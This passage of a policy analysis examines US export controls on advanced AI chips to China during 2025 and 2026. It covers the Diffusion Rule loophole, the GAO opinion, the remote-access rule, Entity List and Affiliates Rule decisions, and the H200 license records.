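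Under that rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a top-tier AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the company that packages the chip, or if the designer meets certain authorization criteria. But the presumption affects only the chip's classification, and whether the chip needs a license still depends on its destination and recipient. For much of the world, only the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement made a license necessary.

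If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was a controlled AI chip and still ship it without a license to an unvetted designer in Singapore. The limit on Chinese-owned firms survived, as BIS had argued, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. That argument doesn't apply to the worldwide requirement, which the Diffusion Rule introduced.

Senator Warren raised the problem in a letter to Kessler, released on July 23, 2026. She used ECRA's right to information to demand documents on the loophole by August 7, and argued that BIS had put the country back in the position that let Huawei get its chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). She also noted Kessler's recent testimony that a manufacturer supplying a Chinese front company would be breaking US rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That is true but offers little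 reassurance, because a front company hides who owns it, and the foundry rule was meant to require a license even when the foundry had been fooled.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made nearly the same complaint in a letter that his committee publicized in August. He was friendlier, thanking Kessler for the May guidance and calling the decision to drop the Diffusion Rule important. He thought many companies already treated the license requirement for foundries as still in force, but he worried that others might not, or might cite the ambiguity as a defense if BIS took action against them. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31 or publish a rule that formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and gave foundries a separate worldwide license requirement.

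BIS seems to have believed that the foundry rule was working. In an April notice, BIS (2026) restated the presumption and cited section 742.6 as the license requirement behind it, although it had said it would not enforce that section's worldwide requirement. On June 17, BIS followed the May guidance with its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), a single question and answer that covered servers and other products containing the chips but did not mention foundries.

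There is little evidence that a foundry used this gap. Warren relied on press reporting that it "may be allowing an unknown number" of high-end chips to reach Beijing. Still, both parties' senior members on the issue had now asked for the same clarification, which BIS could have supplied in a paragraph but did not provide until November.

### GAO opinion B-337935

Warren had first asked GAO, on November 19, 2025, whether the rescission announced in the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO asked for Commerce's views in December and received them at the end of January. It issued its opinion on May 12, 2026, one day short of a year after the press release.

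GAO found that Commerce had only begun the planned rescission, so Congress had nothing final to review. The refusal to enforce, however, was complete and already in effect, and GAO held that it was a rule. Commerce was therefore required to submit it to both chambers and to GAO before it took effect.

The Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which is an agency statement of future effect that, among other things, implements policy or describes the agency's practice. GAO found that the press release met every part of this definition. Commerce had issued it under its own statutory authority, it applied to every regulated company, and it described how the department would act from then on.

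Commerce first argued that the announcement was not final. It relied on a 2018 appeals court decision, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, under which courts review an agency action only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that the case concerned when private parties can sue, which is separate from Congress's right to review rules. GAO also found nothing provisional about the instruction to enforcement staff. Commerce had not asked for comments or issued a draft, and it could not point to any larger procedure that the instruction was part of.

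Commerce had a stronger argument under the Act's exception for rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders. It cited GAO precedents on enforcement discretion. In 2018, for example, GAO had decided that the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal entry fell within the exception, because immigration law already made the conduct an offense and the policy only changed how prosecutors used their time. GAO replied that Commerce had gone beyond reallocating staff by setting aside the rule that imposed the exporters' obligations, so they no longer needed the licenses, reports and checks it required.

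GAO compared this with a January 2026 case in which it had treated a regulator's press statement as a rule. The regulator had announced that certain credit unions no longer needed to report their income from overdraft fees. Commerce also weakened its argument by writing that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

One precedent is harder to reconcile with this result. In 2024 GAO had allowed the Education Department to suspend penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, reasoning that they still owed the money. Exporters were also still formally subject to the Diffusion Rule. GAO distinguished the cases because Education's change was temporary, with interest still accruing and penalties due to return after twelve months, whereas Commerce had set no end date and did not intend to enforce the rule again. The distinction seems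 fair, but it implies that an agency could suspend a rule without telling Congress if it kept the suspension short.

The opinion did not bind Commerce, but once Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record, senators could introduce a joint resolution of disapproval as if Commerce had submitted the policy to Congress.

A resolution was a poor remedy because it would have voided the non-enforcement policy and left the whole Diffusion Rule in place, including the country caps that Moolenaar, Feith and the chip industry all opposed. The Act offers no way to restore only the limits on Chinese-owned firms or only the foundry requirement. Its bar on reissuing a similar rule might also have made a proper repeal harder.

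The opinion made exporters' legal position less certain. Pillsbury pointed out that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that no legally valid action had excused anyone from complying with it. Companies had relied for a year on a press release that should not have taken effect until Congress received it.

### The replacement of November 2026

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, exactly one year after Warren's request to GAO. The new interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went well beyond the repeal and mainly targeted the rental of computing power. Many Chinese companies, unable to lawfully buy the most advanced chips, had apparently begun renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centers.

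An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The total covers everything the data center supplies to such companies, and includes other data centers that share its workloads. The National Law Review worked out how much hardware this means:

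| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The new threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let an exporter send to one customer in a year without a license. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 2,000 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a data center renting out the same capacity today would need a license. But 757 such chips would stay under the threshold and could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training run in about five months. The rule would therefore have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it. A Chinese company that only wants to run finished models could also spread the work over several unconnected data centers.

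An exporter is ordinarily responsible mainly for its own customer, but this rule also requires it to obtain evidence of how the data center screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide this evidence, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Operators that already have the chips also need a license if they start to rent out capacity above the threshold. Those that were doing so before the rule's publication had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS will review applications case by case.

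The control has two notable gaps. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. It also covers only data centers abroad. Chips in an American data center have not left the country, so the rule does not stop a Chinese firm from renting them. In June, Feith had mentioned Ashburn, Virginia, as one place where Chinese companies could do this.

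The rule's other parts deal with the gaps that the press release had left:

- Five countries: BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the new license requirement because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia can therefore no longer hope to pass as an ordinary local buyer.
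- Foundries: a foundry needs a license, whatever the destination, to ship a presumed AI chip for a designer who is neither approved nor authorized, according to the National Law Review (2026). BIS put this in section 744.23, much as Moolenaar had suggested in his second remedy.
- Repeal: BIS removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and most of the special exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rules over foreign-made AI chips.

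### Whether BIS had the power

BIS described the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls." But since 2009 its guidance had been that renting out computing power was outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that such a service "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access, which raises the question of why it wanted the bill if it already had the power. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law.

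Whether BIS needs a new statute depends on the part of the rule. It probably doesn't need one to control the sale of the chips. A seller who ships hardware from the United States is exporting goods, even if the buyer will use them to run a rental service, and BIS has long attached conditions to exports according to how the buyer will use them.

BIS has a harder case against data center operators. An operator in Malaysia that signs a Chinese customer moves no chips. BIS therefore treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which it can license. The approach is ingenious, but it comes close to regulating the service that BIS had said it did not regulate. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition would require a license for operators that were already serving Chinese customers before the rule came out.

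BIS's most doubtful claim is that its 2023 limit on exports "for" a Chinese firm already covered chips that such a firm mainly uses remotely, meaning that it takes more than half of a data center's computing power. On that reading, some rentals that companies thought lawful have needed a license since 2023, and BIS says that those in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about past deals "significant but contestable," and one lawyer likened this one to being told that something new had been there all along.

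On the day of the press release in May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military uses, according to Mondaq's summary. An exporter that sees a red flag is supposed to investigate. If the 2023 limit had already required a license for the largest of these arrangements, BIS would surely have said so in guidance devoted to the subject. A company that followed that guidance in 2025 has a good argument that BIS cannot now penalize it.

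Supporters of the rule can correctly reply that an agency may back a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has, and that a bill's failure to pass does not show what existing law means. But neither point justifies the retroactive reading. Courts may not settle the matter soon, because exporters who depend on BIS for licenses seldom sue it. The first real test will likely come when the bureau tries to penalize an operator with less to lose.

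### Acting first or waiting for Congress

The main argument for BIS acting before Congress is that Congress was slow. The remote access problem had been familiar for years. Ten months after the House vote, the Senate had not passed the bill, which would have to start again if it did not pass before the congressional term ended in January 2027. Chinese companies could have kept renting Blackwells in the meantime. Even if a statute had given BIS authority over remote access, the agency would still have had to set a threshold and decide which data centers count as linked. BIS can also lower the threshold without going back to Congress if Chinese firms learn to work beneath it.

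However, the administration was responsible for the delay since May 2025. BIS eventually restored the limit on Chinese-owned firms, secured the foundry rule and controlled chip sales to data centers with large Chinese customers, all with powers it had held throughout. Urgency was a stronger reason to use those powers in 2025 than it is to stretch the law in 2026.

Those who would rather wait for Congress can point to the Diffusion Rule. One administration issued it in its final days without a proposal, and the next abandoned it in a press release four months later. Data centers take years to plan and pay for, so an operator deciding whether to build in Malaysia has little reason to trust a threshold that the next under secretary can change overnight. A statute would be harder to reverse and would settle whether BIS may regulate the rental itself. It could also protect companies that relied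 on the old advice.

How the administration produced the rule strengthens this argument. BIS's disclaimer credited the text to Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. The committees that oversee BIS can call Kessler to explain the 12 million threshold, but he can reply that others chose it, and National Security Council staff rarely testify. A bill would have passed through committees whose members must defend its terms in public.

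The two approaches are compatible. BIS could have used its existing power to control chip sales immediately and left the operators and past deals to Congress. Members of Congress have since tried to add remote access language to the annual defense bill. The comment period on the rule runs to January 19, 2027, four weeks before existing operators must have their licenses.

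## The Entity List and the suspended Affiliates Rule

Besides controlling chips by type and destination, BIS can restrict trade with a specific company by adding it to the Entity List. It added no one between October 9, 2025, and November 23, 2026. For most of that time, it also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended each listing to companies that the listed firm owns. Both decisions seem to have had more to do with the US-China trade truce than with the bureau's staffing.

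### How a company gets on the list

The Commerce Department started the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it to cover other threats to US national security or foreign policy interests. The End-User Review Committee decides whom to add. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe a company is involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

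The departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but they must be unanimous to remove it or change its entry, so any single department can keep a company on the list. Commerce can also keep a company off the list, because a vote has no effect on exporters until BIS publishes the new entry in the Federal Register. Once the entry is published, BIS will probably refuse applications to send the company the goods its entry covers.

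Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries or other legally separate firms. A listed company could therefore register a new firm and try to keep buying through it until BIS found and listed that firm too. BIS wrote that it had often published extra rules to list such firms, and that each new shell company would take up more of its time. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the job to whack-a-mole in a June 2026 Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

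### The 50 percent test

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule so that it would not have to list affiliates one at a time. The interim final rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company if one or more listed parties together owned at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS copied the test from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

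BIS illustrated the test with two listed companies, A and B. Exporters need a license to send A any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. They need a license to send B only items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. Companies C and D are not on the Entity List. The last two rows of the table are variations on BIS's example.

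| Ownership | Result |
|---|---|
| A owns 35 percent of C, and B owns 15 percent | The restrictions apply to C, on A's stricter terms |
| C owns 50 percent of D | They apply to D as well |
| A owns 34 percent of C, and B owns 15 percent | They do not apply to C automatically |
| A owns 49 percent of C and appoints most of its board | They do not apply to C automatically |

C would face A's terms even if A held 15 percent and B held 35. The restrictions also apply in full to companies further down the ownership chain. A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of D (half of a half), but D falls under the rule because C does.

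A listed company could keep a subsidiary outside the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent, much as Nvidia stayed under the TPP limits with the H20. BIS partly addressed this by telling exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign, and it asked for comments on a lower threshold. The End-User Review Committee could still list such a company by name.

The rule burdened exporters, who could no longer rely on a government list of names. They had to find out who owned each buyer, and BIS could penalize them even for honest mistakes. If they knew a listed party owned part of a company but not how much, they had to find out the share, use a license exception or apply for a license.

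The Affiliates Rule would have added little to BIS's own workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated 245 additional license applications a year. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, according to a July letter from Warren (2026), so the rule would have increased the total by less than 1 percent. It would also have saved staff from listing subsidiaries one at a time.

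The Affiliates Rule probably made little difference for the most advanced AI chips, because the 2023 limit already covered firms anywhere in the world with a Chinese ultimate parent. It mattered more for chipmaking tools, parts and ordinary electronics, which a subsidiary outside China could often buy without a license.

### The suspension and its extension

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The White House had announced the suspension on November 1. Feith told senators that the administration suspended the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. In return, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, minerals that American defense, car and chip companies need and whose supply China dominates.

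BIS did not mention China or rare earths in its notice. It wrote only that it would continue to evaluate the national security and foreign policy interests involved. In September it had concluded, with the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, that the old approach was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security or foreign policy interests." BIS did not withdraw that conclusion in the notice or explain why the country could go a year without the rule.

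BIS scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, "absent a future extension." Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* took these words as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool, and it has. On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended their truce by two months. BIS did not immediately confirm that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised companies to assume that the rule might return.

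On November 5, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027. It gives no reason for the extension. BIS acknowledged that it had not considered the public comments on the rule, although they had been due more than a year earlier. On November 9, China announced a matching two-month extension of its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American companies and bodies, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026).

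Exporters have had trouble telling which requirements still apply, as they did after the press release on the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring tells clients that they must still look into a buyer's ownership during the suspension. That advice seems to conflict with BIS's 2025 notice, which suspended "all changes" that the Affiliates Rule had made to the EAR.

### Thirteen months without a listing

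While BIS kept the automatic test suspended, it also stopped adding companies to the Entity List by name. Warren's letter cites the bureau's annual reports for 463 additions in 2022 and 465 in 2023. Those reports follow the federal fiscal year, so each count probably runs from October to September.

The letter is inconsistent about 2026. Warren writes in the main text that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, and had issued only four Federal Register updates in 2026. In her questions, she asks why there had been "only four additions to the Entity List in 2026." She almost certainly meant updates. Reuters had found no new listings as of June, and its November report, carried by bdnews24 as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), confirms that there had been none since October 2025.

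By June 2026 the gap was already the longest in more than a decade, according to Luck. It ended after 410 days, on November 23, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible chip diversion, and six firms linked to it.

The list was not growing, even though there were companies to add. Reuters reported in June that in 2025 the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that Commerce had not published the entries. At least 75 of the Chinese firms that had gone through the committee worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Officials had also identified dozens of companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Feith told senators the same month that Chinese chip plants reportedly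 producing for Huawei were obvious candidates too.

The Reuters account relies on unnamed sources, but BIS did not deny it. The bureau replied that it uses many tools "on a daily basis" and did not directly address why it had stopped updating the list. Bessent later confirmed publicly that the departments disagreed about at least one company, Megaspeed. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*, he said that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months and that Commerce had not. If Treasury was taking part in the case, then Treasury, Defense and State could have outvoted Commerce and Energy, so either the committee never voted or Commerce did not act on the result.

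The harm from the missing entries probably varies a lot by company. DeepSeek could not lawfully buy advanced AI chips anyway, and most American suppliers know who it is. A listing matters more for an obscure distributor, because suppliers may have no other way to learn that it sells to a military. One of Reuters' sources made this point about the drone suppliers. As long as BIS did not publish their names, an American company could sell them many ordinary goods in good faith.

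### Security controls in trade talks

The administration has said little publicly to defend the pause in listings. People who spoke to Reuters said Under Secretary Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

That fear had some basis. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to China's military, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among them, both of which are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. A cutoff of rare earths could hurt American manufacturers quickly, while the harm from a few more months of purchases by unlisted affiliates is gradual and harder to see. ECRA also allows controls for foreign policy purposes, and improving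 relations with China is one. Because BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule instead of repealing it, the United States can still use the rule as leverage in the next round of talks.

Critics object that the government restricts these companies for their conduct, which a truce doesn't change. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the pause showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool." In Feith's view, shelving the rule reopened a basic way to evade the controls, since listed firms could again buy through affiliates that BIS had not yet named. If its last threat worked, Beijing also has more reason to threaten retaliation over the next control.

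Both sides can cite China's reaction in June. It shows that Beijing will retaliate over a list of names, but it came after Commerce had listed nobody for eight months, and that restraint did not protect the two rare earth companies. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether China would have done more if BIS had published its 100 names.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is easier to defend than the halt in listings. BIS published the suspension with an end date, and the United States got an identifiable concession for it. BIS never announced that it would stop listing companies, so Congress could not weigh what the country was giving up against what it was getting.

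### What Congress could do about a policy choice

More money for BIS would not have changed either decision. The committee had already approved the names, and publishing them takes little work. BIS listed Megaspeed and the six related firms ten days after Bessent complained on television.

The annual report that Congress created in August 2025 leaves out companies that BIS declines to list. Congress could start by requiring Commerce to tell the two oversight committees when it has not published a vote to list a company within, say, 30 days, and to explain why. The President could still bargain, but members would not have to learn about such delays from Reuters, as Warren did.

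Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Under the bill, any member of the End-User Review Committee could propose a listing, and the committee would have to vote within 30 days unless it unanimously agreed to wait. A House version from Representative Ann Wagner allows one 15-day extension and bars the chair from overriding the vote, according to PRIA, a site that summarizes bills. The complaint about slow listings is older than the truce, since the House considered an earlier version on the floor in September 2024, during the Biden administration, according to Congressional Record's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2024).

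A deadline would help with proposals that never reach a vote, but it would do less about the 100 companies in the Reuters report, whose listings were awaiting publication. The House bill sends the committee's decisions to a Commerce official to carry out. Unless that official also has a deadline, Commerce could keep delaying them.

The Congressional Review Act fits the Affiliates Rule better than it fit the AI Diffusion Rule. If a resolution against the one-year suspension had survived a veto, it would have restored the rule that critics wanted. The current extension will probably expire before Congress can pass a resolution against it.

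Writing the 50 percent test into ECRA would be the most lasting remedy, because BIS could no longer suspend it with a Federal Register notice. But negotiators would lose a concession that China evidently values. Beijing might respond with new limits on rare earths, and the President would have less to offer in return for lifting them. A waiver could reduce this problem if the President had to notify Congress and explain each use. The statute would also need to let BIS lower the threshold but not raise it, so that BIS could respond if listed companies began reducing their stakes to 49 percent.

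## Licenses for H200 sales to China and the release of the records

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS set the conditions in a rule the next month, and by May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The public learned that number on November 19, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the bureau's confidential license records. The January rule excluded buyers on the Entity List but let others apply, so the halt in additions to the list also affected who could apply.

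### The case for selling

Trump's December 8 announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra. He said the sales would help keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

David Sacks argued that selling the chips would bring in revenue and preserve American leverage. According to Khawam, his case rested on the claim that the earlier controls had backfired by handing customers to the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon.

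Much depends on whether an H200 sold in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the supply. In 2026 it almost certainly adds to the supply. Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips for the country's AI companies, so Huawei can sell what it produces with or without H200 imports. Sacks's argument gets stronger over a longer period, as Chinese output grows and developers can choose whose hardware to write their software for.

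But Beijing has a large say in that choice. In 2025 it told companies not to buy H20s. When Trump approved the H200, it told them to pause their orders, and it later reportedly made them buy domestic chips alongside the imports. Sacks said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the refusal was a negotiating tactic. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better." Beijing can let in H200s while Huawei is short of chips and block them later, which leaves Washington with less leverage than Sacks expected.

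### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above that chip.

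The exporter must also show that its sales to China stay within a cap:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The exporter calculates the cap separately for each chip and counts US sales from the day the chip first shipped. Sales from 2024 and 2025 therefore created a large allowance before the first Chinese order. Khawam put it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies American sales of about 1.8 million. That is roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The cap would, however, stop Nvidia from selling another chip designed only for China, as it did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

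Applicants must certify more than the supply and security conditions described earlier. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or be a military end user, and no listed entity or military end user may use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch. An applicant can also get the easier review by promising to submit the certification before export.

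The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships the same chips to China from anywhere else (Covington, 2026).

### The 25 percent payment

Nvidia's suppliers assemble the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sold directly to China would not pass through an American port. Trump requires them to travel through the United States so that the government can collect 25 percent of their value, according to a New York Times investigation that The Business Times carried as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*. This route also lets the American laboratory test the chips.

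The government collects the money as a tariff on imports. The administration imposed the tariff alongside the January rule and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security.

Critics have questioned whether this is legal. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge for license applications. Trump first described the arrangement as a cut of sales to China in return for permission to make them, which comes close to violating both bans. Collecting the money at import helps the government's case, because the chips do enter the country and are subject to duty there. But they enter only to be re-exported to China, so it is hard to see how they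 threaten American security as imports. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest standing to sue, though they need BIS to approve their next applications, which may deter them.

The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving the licenses. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chips in China. If the tariff applied to all of it, the Treasury would receive about $600 million.

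### Whether anyone can check the conditions

BIS can check some of the certifications without leaving the United States. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's books show what it sold to American customers. But the conditions meant to keep the chips away from China's military concern what happens in a Chinese data center after delivery.

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the certifications face "significant verification challenges." Companies can redirect chips once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. McGuire concluded that a policy of selling AI chips to China could not be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should sell none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions in February, telling Congress that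 Nvidia "must live with" them.

Critics could point to the first approvals as a good example. BIS cleared New Matrix, a company less than two years old, to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters who went to its listed address in Beijing found an unfinished shell, and the property managers had no record of the firm. Its owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Reporters also found an empty office at the address of a second assembler, Maginfra. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2023.

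An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, since it might do its work elsewhere. But both firms would pass chips on to someone else, and the rule's conditions on physical security and customer screening apply to the final recipient. Even if BIS had kept the Affiliates Rule in force, it might not have helped, because it applied only to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and the ties in these cases are mainly through people rather than ownership.

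BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications. More staff could have made a difference here, because a visit to New Matrix's address would have raised the question before approval. An official visit would have required Beijing's cooperation, but officials could have noticed without it how little public information there was about the company.

### What the records show

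The committee's records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That is about 26 percent of the chips requested. The table uses the amounts in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and adds one Nvidia approval, for the ride-hailing company DiDi, from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The table counts subsidiaries with their parent companies.

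| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Share of all approved chips | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% | 2025 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% | – |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 11.3% | – |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 8.5% | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 0.5% | June 2026 |

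These seven buyers account for 68 percent of the approved chips, and the remaining 283,088 were for others.

The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS set a ceiling on what one supplier could sell to one customer. If so, the 26 percent figure is weak evidence of how closely officials looked at the buyers, because a uniform ceiling would cut the total just as much if they examined none of them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the figure as a sign of restraint, telling CNBC that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and was not approving everything.

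The approvals are also a poor guide to what China received. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped." Around the time of the tables, Reuters reported that about ten companies had clearance but none had taken delivery, according to Outlook India. Kessler told the House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

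Shipments probably grew after that. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue would equal 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the approved number. The true figure could be lower because the revenue included related products. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said sales were low because Beijing had been slow to authorize imports. If he is right, China's government limited the number of H200s in the country more than any American condition did.

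### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Four of the buyers appear on the Defense Department's 1260H list of companies it considers to be aiding China's military. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips and asked whether Commerce had done any serious security review. His figure refers to approvals, since the records do not show deliveries.

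Tencent was the only one of the four companies on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on June 8, 2026, four weeks after the date of the tables. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 122,000 for the other three.

The timing is a weaker defense than it looks, because officials deciding on Alibaba's chips that spring had good reason to know what the Pentagon thought of the company. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon posted a version of the list with all three names in February and withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The Defense Department is also one of the departments that may review license applications.

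None of this made the licenses unlawful. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts defense contracts and federal spending, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List and buyers that meet the EAR's definition of a military end user, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon could therefore call Tencent a military company while the Commerce Department approved sales to it. Congress or BIS could end this mismatch by adding the list to the rule's exclusions. If the rule had excluded listed companies from the start, it would have blocked Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17 percent of the total, but would have stopped sales to Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only from June 8.

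### The companies' and the bureau's replies

BIS answered that the records showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress" about both approvals and rejections. It pointed to the extra security requirements in the January rule and told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Nvidia said that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorized, that the review had taken more than half a year, and that the approvals carried strict conditions. AMD said it complied with American export law. The day after the release, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

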